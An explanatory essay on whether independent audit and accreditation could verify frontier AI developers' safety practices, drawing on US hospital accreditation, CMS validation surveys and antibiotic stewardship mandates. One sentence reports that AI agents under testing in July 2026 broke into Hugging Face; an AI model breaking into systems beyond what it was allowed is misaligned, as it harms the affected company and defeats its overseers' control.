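# Accreditation and audit standards for verifying AI developers' safety practices

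## What accreditation and audit mean, and the argument for applying them to AI developers

In accreditation and audit, someone qualified examines whether an organisation does what it claims to do or what others require of it. Hospitals and listed companies have undergone such checks for decades, but the companies that train the most capable AI systems still do most of their own checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders examine AI less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and propose independent auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information.

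Some developers now accept part of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents. In one of these, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could meet this pledge by working with either an auditor or an evaluator, although the two do different jobs.

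### The vocabulary, with a hospital as the example

To receive payment from Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people, a hospital must meet health and safety rules called the Conditions of Participation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme. According to its *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, a hospital can show that it meets the conditions through a survey by a state agency acting for CMS, or through accreditation by a private body that CMS has approved, such as the Joint Commission. Accreditation gives the hospital *deemed status*, which means CMS accepts the accreditation as proof that the hospital meets these conditions. CMS still investigates complaints and carries out random validation surveys of accredited hospitals, according to the Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet*.

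The *standard* here is the written set of requirements the Joint Commission judges the hospital against. It is based on the Medicare conditions and the Joint Commission's own National Performance Goals, as its *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026) explains. The *survey* is the on-site visit. Surveyors usually come unannounced, trace the care that particular patients received, read documents and interview staff, according to the Joint Commission's *Accreditation Process Overview Fact Sheet*.

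Much of that work is *audit*, in which a qualified party examines evidence to decide whether an organisation's claims are true, or whether it meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish common definitions for this work. Under those in *Conformity assessment* (2020), someone must set the requirements before an audit begins, so that the auditor knows what information to gather. In an *inspection*, by contrast, the inspector examines a thing and decides whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement where they are only general. For example, a surveyor is inspecting when they try a fire door, and auditing when they check six months of infection records against a written rule.

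ISO/IEC also distinguish *verification*, which confirms a claim about something that has already happened, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify an AI developer's statement that it ran a certain test in March. A statement that the public can safely use the model next year is a prediction, so an auditor can at most judge whether the evidence makes it plausible.

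*Certification* is a third party's written statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. *Accreditation* has two meanings. In healthcare, it is formal recognition that a hospital meets a standard. In the ISO system, it is recognition that a certifying body is competent and impartial enough to certify others. By ISO's usage, the Joint Commission certifies hospitals, and CMS, which approves the Joint Commission after reviewing its standards and survey methods, does something close to accrediting it. ISO itself writes standards but does not certify or accredit anyone. A proposal to "accredit" in AI could therefore concern either the developers or, as Brundage and colleagues intend, the firms that audit them.

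In AI, an *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The closest equivalent in a hospital is a test of a ventilator, while an audit would examine the department that maintains the ventilators. Evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make their results informative outside the test settings. A good score also doesn't show whether the company acted on its bad scores.

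The Joint Commission's voluntary AI certification, launched in June 2026, is another source of confusion. Healthcare Dive reported that it recognises healthcare organisations that manage data, bias, monitoring and staff training well. It does not cover the companies that train the models.

### Who does the checking

Assessors classify checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A hospital's own quality department performs a *first-party* check when it reviews infection control. A *second-party* checker has a user's interest in the hospital. ISO/IEC include both purchasers and regulators who protect consumers in this group, so CMS qualifies both as a regulator and as a payer for care. A *third-party* checker is independent of the hospital and has no user's interest in it, and the Joint Commission claims to be one.

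When a hospital hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, the consultant's work is a first-party check, not a third-party one. The same rule would apply to a firm that an AI developer hires and directs.

Most of what the public learns about AI safety comes from first-party checks, in which developers test their own models and publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a release. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, an essay by an assurance practitioner, compares this to a company's management preparing its own accounts, which is useful, but argues that every serious assurance profession has learned to want more. An outside accountant follows a published method and can be sued for bad work or lose their licence. First-party checks still vary in quality. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*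 (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an audit department inside the developer might oversee catastrophic risks. Such a department could know the company far better than an outside auditor would, but it would share an employer with the people it audits.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the best. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts the weights, and the model's behaviour results from this process rather than from instructions written line by line.

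The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In *pretraining*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. A language model's task is typically to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refinement.

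In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on selected examples and then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Outsiders begin to have difficulty at this stage because the choice of what to reward shapes the model's behaviour, but the reward scheme does not appear in the finished product. Since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

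Throughout training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at different points. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so there may be many checkpoints, and testing one does not establish how a later one behaves. The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface. It may use the system internally before releasing it to customers, or instead of releasing it, and it keeps updating the system after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know least about models in internal use.

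### What a developer's safety practices consist of

The central document is the *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which risks it measures, at what thresholds it acts and how. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, finds that frameworks share several parts: evaluations for severe risks, information security, safeguards on deployment, and arrangements for holding the company to its commitments. Many frameworks rely on if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitoring.

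The evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, and *red teams* attack the model to find ways around its protections. *Safeguards* include filters that block harmful requests and rules about who may use the model. *Security* mainly means preventing theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any of the developer's controls. Staff also need a way to record and report *incidents*, and someone has to decide, based on all of this, whether to *release* the model.

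That last decision is the hardest to check from outside. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to validate a developer's judgement, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Evidence that any of these practices reduce real-world risk is also limited, partly because so few incidents are reported publicly.

An auditor could check whether a developer does what its own framework or the law requires (a *compliance audit*), or whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low (an *adequacy audit*). A hospital whose staff follow a poor infection-control manual exactly would pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy audit.

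### The argument in six premises

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for bringing in outsiders. Developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build, and the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to ship it. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details are trade secrets and others would help attackers. An auditor can read the secrets and publish only the conclusion, as happens already when companies open their books to accountants or their networks to security testers. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, METR and Apollo Research among them, and so have a stake in the answer. The reasoning can still stand or fall on its own, and when combined with the experience of hospitals it comes to this:

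1. When a standard requires a safety programme and surveyors check for it, organisations adopt the programme.
2. A programme that an organisation has adopted, and that inspectors check, improves results.
3. Auditors report what they find.
4. Competition does not wear the standard down.
5. There is a standard against which an auditor can judge an AI developer.
6. An outsider can establish the relevant facts about training.

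Therefore audits could verify AI developers' safety practices and make them safer.

The conclusion joins two claims that need different support. Verification alone needs a standard definite enough to test against (premise 5), access to the facts (premise 6) and an auditor who reports them honestly (premise 3). If any of these is missing, the auditor's signature means little. Even with all three, competition could weaken the standard until almost any company met it. A certificate would then be accurate but provide little evidence of safety.

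The claim that audits make developers safer also depends on the other three premises. Companies must respond to the requirement by building the programme, not just producing the paperwork for one (premise 1). The programme must reduce harm (premise 2). The standard must stay demanding while rivals race to release (premise 4). Brundage and colleagues see a danger to premise 4 if only some developers submit to audit, because those developers bear a burden that their less careful competitors avoid.

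Expecting an audit can improve safety even if the audit verifies little. A hospital that appoints an infection specialist because surveyors are coming has the specialist regardless of what the surveyors notice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies expecting an outside review might likewise invest earlier in safeguards. But if the auditors could not see the relevant facts, nobody outside the companies would know whether they had done so.

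None of the six can safely be assumed. The hospital system gives reason to worry about honest reporting. CMS has approved nine accreditors for Medicare-certified facilities, and approved accreditors survey more than 9,000 providers a year. CMS (2026) tightened its oversight of them in a June 2026 rule. The concerns it listed included that accreditors sell consulting to the facilities they accredit, often just before a survey, and that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare or Medicaid had expelled them over quality and safety.

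The lack of a common standard is a problem specific to AI. In the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, a "high" risk rating meant "do not release" at Meta, while at OpenAI it called for safeguards and security controls. An auditor could check each company against its own rule without learning which was taking the greater risk.

Facts about training are harder for outsiders to check than the finished model, and even the model is hard to examine in the time they get. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 are often necessary. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence the audits give, but concede that the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

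Governments and private bodies have run accreditation and audit schemes in hospitals and other industries for long enough to leave records. Those records can provide evidence on the first four premises, but they cannot settle the last two. A surveyor can check a hospital's account of its infection control by visiting the ward, but an auditor who doubts a developer's account of a training run can only consult the checkpoints, logs and staff that the developer makes available.

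## How a hospital accreditation survey works

Hospitals accept surveys because Medicare payment depends on them. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, 3,503 of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare (82%) qualified through a private accreditor, an arrangement called deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). State agencies surveyed the others. The Joint Commission is by far the largest of the four accreditors of general hospitals and accredits about 2,900 of them.

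### How private accreditation became a route into Medicare

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it named the Joint Commission in the statute. Hospitals accredited by the Commission counted as meeting the federal conditions, and no agency had to approve the Commission's standards or methods first. In 1972 Congress told the Medicare agency to check the Commission's hospital surveys and report the results every year. A 2008 law extended those checks to all accreditors. According to CMS, the Commission's hospital programme kept its special legal position until 15 July 2010 and has needed the agency's approval since then.

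To win approval from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an accreditor must show that its requirements meet or exceed Medicare's and that it surveys hospitals in much the same way as state agencies do. CMS examines the accreditor's finances and its surveyors' training, watches a survey, and grants approval for up to six years.

Accreditors may require more than Medicare does, and for decades the Joint Commission required much more. In 2025 it announced a rewrite of its hospital standards that removed more than 700 requirements, effective January 2026. It said that many of them went beyond federal rules or duplicated other requirements, and that their benefit did not justify the effort hospitals spent on them. It grouped the main extra requirements it kept into the National Performance Goals. Hospitals now have less to prepare for, but accreditation is closer to the legal minimum,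 so patients can learn less from it about whether a hospital exceeds that minimum. The agency has pushed in a similar direction, proposing in 2024 that accreditors adopt the wording of the Medicare conditions as their minimum while remaining free to add to it.

### Application and arrival

A hospital applies to an accreditor and pays it a fee. The application describes the hospital's sites, services and opening hours, which the accreditor uses to decide how many surveyors to send and for how long. A hospital seeking deemed status for the first time must meet every Medicare condition. If the surveyors find that it fails one, the accreditor must turn the hospital down, and the hospital must fix the problem and have a second survey. Accreditation then lasts up to three years.

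Surveyors must arrive without warning so that they see the hospital on an ordinary day, but in practice accreditors have been less strict. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), which finalized a rule proposed in 2024, describes how hospitals could predict when a survey was coming. Accreditors generally return 32 to 36 months after the last survey, and some came in the same week or month of every cycle. Some let facilities name "blackout" dates when they did not want a visit. A request for payment or an address check could also reveal the timing if the accreditor always sent it shortly before the survey. Some accreditors gave up to an hour's notice on the day.

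Hospitals defended the hour's notice mainly as a security measure. They told CMS that impostors had used fake credentials to get into facilities, and that advance notice let guards and receptionists know whom to expect. One commenter said that the Joint Commission's notice came with the surveyors' photographs and biographies. Others wanted as much as 24 hours so that the right managers would be there to answer questions, and argued that nobody could change the outcome of a survey in so short a time. CMS was not persuaded. It replied that state surveyors never give notice, that no hospital under their supervision had reported an impostor, and that hospitals can check identities at the door.

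An hour's notice affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Staff can clear a blocked corridor or call in extra nurses before the surveyors reach the ward, but they would struggle to invent six months of infection records. The preparations the agency has in mind include repainting, cancelling leave and going back over medical records.

### What the surveyors do

The surveyors show identification, then hold an opening meeting and ask for documents such as policies, committee minutes, staff qualifications and a list of current patients. They use the patient list to choose patients whose care they will follow, a method known as *tracing*.

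Suppose the surveyors choose a woman who came in with a broken hip. One of them reads her record and then retraces her route through the emergency department, the operating theatre and the ward. At each stop the surveyor asks the staff on duty how they handled her care, and compares their answers with the record and the hospital's policy. If the policy requires a second check of a drug dose and the record shows only one, the surveyor reads other patients' records to find out whether this was a single lapse or normal practice. This part of the survey is the most likely to reveal that nobody on the ward has read a policy, even an excellent one.

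Meanwhile another surveyor inspects the building against the Life Safety Code, a set of fire-safety rules for features such as sprinklers, smoke barriers and escape routes. The survey is supposed to fit around the hospital's work. A nurse helping with records leaves if a patient needs her, and surveyors can telephone a specialist at another site, as CMS told hospitals that worried about disruption.

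### Scoring, correction and refusal

The Joint Commission places each failure on a grid according to its likelihood of harming a patient, a visitor or a member of staff (low, moderate or high) and how far it has spread (limited, a pattern or widespread). An out-of-date form in one clinic would rank lowest, and the use of a faulty method to sterilise instruments in every operating theatre would rank highest. The position on the grid determines how much the hospital must do in response.

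Medicare rates deficiencies on its own scale, and that rating determines whether a hospital keeps its deemed status. Each condition, such as infection control or nursing services, contains several narrower requirements, which CMS calls standards. CMS's rule defines a *standard-level* deficiency as a breach of one or more standards that is not serious enough to put compliance with the whole condition in doubt. A *condition-level* deficiency substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. The worst condition-level deficiencies are cases of *immediate jeopardy*, in which the breach has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death.

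Surveyors have to judge how serious each breach is, because a single one can reach condition level if it is bad enough. CMS has found survey reports in which accreditors graded a problem lower than their own notes supported, and it warns that this may make the number of refusals misleadingly low.

The hospital responds to the findings with a *plan of correction*, which states what it will change and by when. For lesser findings, the Joint Commission normally accepts written evidence of the fix, due within 60 days. For serious findings, surveyors return to check that the problem has been fixed.

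Few hospitals are denied accreditation. In fiscal year 2021, the four accreditors carried out 1,186 initial and renewal surveys of general hospitals and issued 21 denials, according to CMS. Another 69 hospitals withdrew voluntarily. The Joint Commission issued four denials in 913 surveys, while DNV, a smaller competitor, issued 13 in 167. The count of denials does not separate new applicants, whom accreditors must refuse for any condition-level failure, from hospitals that already had accreditation, so the share of existing hospitals that lost it was probably even lower. The pandemic had delayed many surveys that year.

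A hospital that loses deemed status stays in Medicare under the state agency's supervision while it corrects the problem. If it succeeds, CMS restores its deemed status and returns it to the accreditor's oversight. If it doesn't succeed in a reasonable time, CMS ends its participation in Medicare, and it can also lose Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Few hospitals could easily survive that, so the threat is powerful, but regulators have reason to hesitate before closing the only hospital in a town.

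For now, a hospital can be terminated from Medicare and keep its accreditation, as some facilities have done. Under the 2024 proposal, an accreditor would have five business days to revoke accreditation after CMS notified it of a termination, and the hospital would have to satisfy the state agency before it could return to Medicare. The final rule will impose strict timelines for revocation and barriers to re-entry from June 2027, according to *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* (2026), an article in the medical laboratory magazine MLO.

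### How the government checks the accreditor

Most visits by state surveyors to accredited hospitals follow a complaint. State surveyors made 3,491 complaint visits to hospitals in fiscal year 2019. Between 2019 and 2021, complaint surveys of accredited hospitals found 1,210 condition-level deficiencies, most often in patients' rights, nursing and infection control. These findings are weak evidence of the accreditors' accuracy, because a complaint may arrive two years after the last accreditation survey, when the hospital has changed.

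The *validation survey* is a better test. A state team repeats the whole survey within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor found. CMS then compares the two reports. If the state team cited a condition-level deficiency and the accreditor cited nothing comparable, CMS treats the accreditor as having missed it. The *disparity rate* follows from this:

disparity rate = validation surveys in which the accreditor missed at least one condition-level deficiency ÷ all validation surveys

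In fiscal year 2019, states carried out 99 validation surveys of general hospitals, equal to about 7% of the accreditors' own surveys. Accreditors had missed a serious problem in 42 of the 99 (42%), compared with 47% the year before. The table shows the latest figures CMS has published for the main kinds of facility.

| Facility | Validation surveys, FY 2019 | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate, FY 2019 | Disparity rate, Oct 2019 to Mar 2020 |
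|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 45% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 100% (5 surveys) |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 42% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 18% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 20% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 12% |

The official rate can make accreditors look better than they are, because it divides by all the surveys, including those in which the state found nothing serious for them to miss. State teams found serious deficiencies in 48 general hospitals, and in 42 of these (88%) the accreditor had missed at least one. Home health agencies have the lowest rate in the table, at 8%, because state surveyors seldom find serious problems there. CMS points out that these agencies treat people at home, so they have no building that could fail a fire inspection.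 But in the eight cases where the state did find serious deficiencies, accreditors had missed at least one in seven.

Accreditors can object to the measure on several grounds, and CMS accepts much of this criticism. The method assumes that any deficiency the state team found already existed when the accreditor visited, though a hospital can change in 60 days. The samples are also small. If the 99 hospitals were a random sample, chance could move the 42% by about ten points in either direction, and DNV's rate of 67% for the last period is based on nine surveys. The scoring is all-or-nothing, so an accreditor that catches four serious deficiencies and misses a fifth gets the same score as one that misses all five. In each of the five psychiatric hospitals behind the 100% rate, the Joint Commission had made some findings that matched the state's. Several of the deficiencies it missed there concerned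 paperwork, such as written notice to patients of how the hospital had decided their grievances.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The 60-day gap could explain a lapse in record-keeping or staffing, but smoke barriers and sprinkler systems rarely deteriorate that fast, and state teams often cite problems with them. Over the two years, state teams cited sprinkler problems in hospitals 165 times, and accreditors had missed 53 of those. All-or-nothing scoring does exaggerate the failure, but CMS counts a match even if the accreditor graded the same problem as minor. CMS also suggests that small samples push the rate up, and gives an example in which 12 misses in 77 surveys (16%) become 12 misses in 38 (32%). But with half as many surveys, the number of misses would be expected to fall by about half too. A smaller sample makes the rate less certain, and the rate could as easily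 come out too low as too high.

The problem extends beyond fire safety. In the Joint Commission's hospital surveys for fiscal year 2019, the disparity rate was 31% for health and safety conditions and 23% for the physical environment. In the following five months, the rates were 8% and 35%, respectively. Even with a generous allowance for flaws in the measure, two teams surveying the same hospital within two months of each other disagreed about serious matters too often for patients to treat accreditation as proof that a hospital meets the conditions.

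CMS has been slow to act on this. CMS itself says disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most kinds of facility since 2000. Yet from fiscal year 2011 to 2021 it approved ten new accreditation programmes and renewed 43. It refused no applications and put no accreditor on conditional approval, though applicants withdrew four applications and left eight incomplete. For years it also scored accreditors on matters such as whether their letters to facilities contained the required information, and average scores were mostly above 90%. CMS retired these measures in 2020 after recognising that they were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance.

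On 4 March 2020, CMS also suspended validation surveys because of COVID-19, and it did none in fiscal year 2021. These surveys provide the better evidence of how accurate hospital accreditors are. The September 2025 CMS report therefore has no new rates, and CMS promises figures for 2022 to 2024 in the next one. The June 2026 rule still relies on the fiscal year 2019 rates, the latest available, which come from surveys more than six years old.

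CMS has meanwhile changed how it checks accreditors. Under a pilot that began in 2018, observers accompany the accreditor's team and score its work, which spares the hospital a second full survey. They observed 30 surveys in fiscal year 2019. CMS paused the pilot in August 2019 and resumed it in fiscal year 2024. The 2026 rule makes direct observation a regular part of oversight, and according to CMS, an accreditor that scores badly will have to submit a public correction plan. Direct observation can show why a team misses things, which a comparison of two reports cannot. But surveyors who know they are being graded will probably take more care than usual. CMS objects to giving hospitals an hour's notice for the same reason. The 2024 proposal still used second surveys, to calculate an *outcome* disparity rate as well as a *process* rate. The outcome rate matters more because it doesn't depend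 on how surveyors behave when observed.

### The accreditors' consulting business

Some accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they judge. They explain the standards, review policies and run mock surveys that end in a written report. In September 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* raised concerns about accreditors' performance and their consulting, and CMS opened an investigation. In December 2018 CMS asked for comments and received 128, which were split about evenly.

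Accreditors and the hospitals that buy their advice mostly saw no conflict of interest. According to CMS's summary, they argued that accreditors understand the Medicare conditions better than anyone, that the advice improves care, that the income from it is modest, and that internal firewalls separate consultants from surveyors. Many added that CMS already had a firewall policy for such consulting, but CMS replied that it did not.

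The other half, which included one accreditor, pointed to the incentives. An accreditor might overlook a client's deficiencies so that its advice appears to have worked, or exaggerate the deficiencies of a hospital that has not bought advice yet. NCHR, a research nonprofit that takes no money from the companies whose products it studies, argues that the practice undermines the integrity of accreditation, and cites the disparity rates in support. High disparity rates fit that explanation, but they would also fit hurried surveys or poor training in fire safety. To tell these apart, someone would have to compare the rates of consulting clients with those of other hospitals. CMS asked commenters in 2018 for information that might prove or refute a link, but those who saw a conflict argued from incentives.

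If this consulting were banned, hospitals could still get the same services from independent consultants. CMS believes these consultants have no conflict of interest because they do not later decide whether the hospital complies.

CMS proposed remedies for accreditors' conflicts of interest in February 2024. Under the proposal, an accreditor could not sell consulting to a facility before its first survey, in the 12 months before a scheduled re-accreditation survey, or in response to a complaint about it. Accreditors would have to report on their consulting twice a year and put in writing how they keep it separate from accreditation. Their owners and staff could not take part in the survey of any facility they had ties to, or had been tied to in the past two years. CMS had recently found two surveyors who worked for a facility that their accreditor was evaluating. It also noted that accreditors'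 board members often run hospitals that the accreditor evaluates, and asked whether this was a conflict too.

Some commenters argued that Congress had never given CMS power over accreditors' business practices. CMS disagreed and issued the final rule in June 2026. The rule restricts consulting during set periods and in response to complaints, though accreditors and facilities may still communicate about other things, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation organizations, limits fee-based consulting*. It also extends the ban on involvement in surveys to the immediate families of people with ties to a facility. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027. Even CMS's original proposal would have let an accreditor advise an established hospital for about two years of each three-year cycle and then survey it.

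## Antibiotic stewardship in American hospitals as a test of mandated programmes

The argument's first premise is that organisations adopt a safety programme when a standard requires one and surveyors check for it. Antibiotic stewardship is a good test of this because the Joint Commission's requirement took effect in January 2017 and the federal government has counted hospitals' programmes every year since 2014.

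### What a stewardship programme does

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics that patients do not need, or continue them for too long. The Joint Commission's *Approved* (2016), which announced its stewardship standard, cites an estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that 20% to 50% of antibiotics in American acute care hospitals are unnecessary or inappropriate. Unneeded antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread and leave patients vulnerable to *Clostridioides difficile*, which infects the gut. *Small Hospitals Struggle to Field Antibiotic Stewardship Teams* (Diamond, 2019) puts the bacterium's toll in the United States at nearly 500,000 infections and about 15,000 deaths a year.

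A stewardship programme makes a specific team responsible for reducing this waste. The team has two main methods. Under *preauthorisation*, a doctor needs the team's approval before giving certain drugs. Under *prospective audit and feedback*, a team member reviews prescriptions after treatment has begun and contacts the doctor about any that look wrong. For example, a patient with suspected pneumonia may start on a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria. Two days later the laboratory identifies the cause, and a pharmacist calls to suggest a narrower antibiotic or none at all.

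In March 2014 CDC recommended, in a *Vital Signs* report, that every hospital have such a programme. It set out seven components in CDC's *Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2014):

- Leadership commitment: the hospital provides staff, money and information technology.
- Accountability: one leader answers for the programme's results.
- Drug expertise: one pharmacist leads the work of improving antibiotic use.
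- Action: the hospital carries out recommended measures, such as reviewing every prescription after 48 hours.
- Tracking: the programme monitors its own work, which may include prescribing and resistance.
- Reporting: doctors, nurses and other relevant staff regularly receive this information.
- Education: staff and patients learn about resistance and good prescribing.

All seven concern how a hospital organises the work. None sets a limit on how many antibiotics it may use.

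### From recommendation to requirement

The Joint Commission turned the recommendation into a condition of accreditation. It joined more than 150 organisations at a White House forum on stewardship in June 2015, circulated a draft standard for review that November and December, and announced the final version in mid-2016. The standard, MM.09.01.01, took effect on 1 January 2017 with eight *elements of performance*, the Joint Commission's term for a standard's individual requirements. One incorporated CDC's seven core elements. Others required a team with members from several professions, written protocols, data on the programme, and action on needed improvements.

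The Joint Commission told hospitals what its surveyors would ask for. Surveyors would ask the hospital's leaders, in a session with them, how they had made stewardship a priority, and might request strategic plans or budgets. The hospital needed a document, which could be short, describing how its programme addressed each of the seven core elements. Surveyors would ask what training staff received but would not check personnel records to confirm it. A hospital could meet the staff education requirement by handing out written material such as its antibiogram, a summary of which drugs work against the bacteria found locally. It also had to educate patients, but surveyors would not interview patients about this.

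The hospital also had to collect, analyse and report data, but the Joint Commission let it choose which data. Surveyors would then ask what the data had shown and what the hospital had done about it. A hospital whose data showed no need for improvement could simply share them. The freedom to choose made sense for small hospitals with poor computer systems. But it also allowed a hospital to pick a measure on which it already did well, and it left surveyors with no common figure for comparing hospitals.

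Besides reading documents, surveyors following a patient's care could ask doctors and nurses what they had been taught. They would not pass a team of one pharmacist and one nurse if the hospital had doctors available to join.

Medicare's own requirement came later, in a September 2019 rule from CMS that gave all participating acute care and critical access hospitals until 30 March 2020 to have a programme, according to the American Hospital Association. The rule also covered hospitals that the Joint Commission does not accredit. It makes the programme's leaders responsible for basing it on nationally recognised guidelines, training staff and documenting the work. The programme must also document that every department uses antibiotics in line with evidence.

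In January 2023 the Joint Commission introduced twelve new elements of performance, partly to match Medicare's condition. Its guide to the change, *Antibiotic Stewardship*, explains that they were more specific than the earlier requirements. Hospitals now had to measure antibiotic use in *days of therapy* per 1,000 patient days or days present, or report it to CDC. (One drug given to one patient on one day counts as one day of therapy.) They also had to use either preauthorisation or prospective review, put at least two evidence-based treatment guidelines into practice, and check whether doctors followed at least one of them. A surveyor could now ask for a particular number, although the hospital still chose the guidelines and no level of use counted as a failure.

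### Adoption

In the main study of adoption, published in 2023, Erin O'Leary and other CDC researchers found that the share of acute care hospitals meeting all seven core elements rose from 41% in 2014 to 95% in 2021. Neuhauser and McDonald (2026), in *CDC Antibiotic Stewardship Updates*, extended the series to 2024 and gave separate figures for critical access (small rural) hospitals.

| Year | All hospitals meeting all seven | Critical access hospitals meeting all seven | Main events |
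|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40.9% | 19.6% | CDC publishes the core elements |
| 2015 | 48.1% | 26.3% | National action plan; White House forum |
| 2016 | 64.1% | 43.0% | Joint Commission announces its standard |
| 2017 | 76.4% | 57.8% | Joint Commission standard takes effect |
| 2018 | 84.8% | 73.2% | |
| 2019 | 88.9% | 79.5% | Medicare issues its rule |
| 2020 | 90.6% | 82.7% | Medicare's deadline |
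| 2021 | 94.9% | 88.9% | |
| 2022 | 96.7% | 92.9% | |
| 2023 | 96.4% | 91.6% | Twelve new elements take effect |
| 2024 | 97.5% | 94.1% | |

These figures come from hospitals' own answers to an annual survey by the National Healthcare Safety Network, CDC's reporting system. More than 4,000 hospitals reply each year, and 5,212 did for 2024. Infection-prevention staff usually fill in the form, with help from pharmacists and doctors where the hospital has them. Auditors would call these first-party claims. The mandate may have made them less reliable, because from 2017 a hospital that reported having no programme was also admitting that it fell short of its accreditor's standard.

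Far fewer hospitals meet a stricter measure. In 2022 CDC selected six *priorities*, more demanding versions of six of the core elements that experts consider especially effective. For leadership commitment, CDC's *Priorities for Hospital Core Element Implementation* requires that the programme's leaders have stewardship written into their contract, job description or performance review. For accountability, a physician and a pharmacist must lead the programme together. CDC counted 479 hospitals (9.5%) that met all six priorities in 2021, when 95% met the seven core elements, and another 2,308 (45.6%) that met four or five priorities. The share meeting all six was still 10% in 2022, according to Gouin, Kabbani and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation of the Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs*, and 16% in 2024, according to Neuhauser and McDonald.

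### How much of the rise the mandate caused

The timing only partly supports Diamond's claim that the Joint Commission prodded hospitals into action. By the 2016 survey, the last before the standard took effect, the share of hospitals meeting all seven core elements had already risen by 23 of the 54 percentage points it would gain by 2021. CDC was urging hospitals to start programmes throughout this period. A 2015 national action plan set the goal of having the core elements in every hospital that received federal money, and some states, including California, had passed their own laws.

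The Joint Commission may still deserve some credit for the early rise. Hospitals had known what was coming since the draft standard of late 2015, and those expecting surveyors in 2017 had reason to start early. Hospitals may also have answered the 2016 survey after the standard took effect. CDC slides list January 2019 as the planned launch of the 2018 questions, and if the 2016 survey followed the same calendar, hospitals described their 2016 programmes when the standard was already in force.

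Critical access hospitals offer a rough comparison group. *Use of leading practices in US hospital antimicrobial stewardship programs* (Stenehjem, Braun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Joint Commission accredited about 77% of general hospitals but 27% of critical access hospitals. If the Commission's standard was the main cause of improvement, critical access hospitals should have fallen further behind after 2016. Between 2016 and 2018, however, the share of them meeting all seven elements rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for hospitals overall. Critical access hospitals had more room to improve. Their gain was equivalent to 53% of those that fell short in 2016, compared with 58% for all hospitals, so the two groups improved at about the same pace.

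The standard can directly explain only part of that 30-point rise. If accredited critical access hospitals started at the same 43% as the rest, and all of them met all seven elements by 2018, they would have contributed about 16 points, leaving 14 to hospitals that the standard did not bind. Mandates may still have influenced those hospitals, because they could see that Medicare was preparing a condition that would apply to them too.

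Few hospitals had yet to adopt antibiotic stewardship when Medicare's deadline arrived in 2020, but the requirement may have helped to bring in those that remained. In Oregon, the share of hospitals reporting all the core elements rose from 76% in 2019 to 95% in 2022, according to *Changes in Antimicrobial Stewardship (AS) Core Element Implementation among Oregon Hospitals* (McGregor, Iguchi and Breitenstein, 2023). The national share rose eight points over the same years. The pandemic left many of Oregon's hospitals short of staff during this period, which makes it less likely that they would have progressed as quickly without a deadline.

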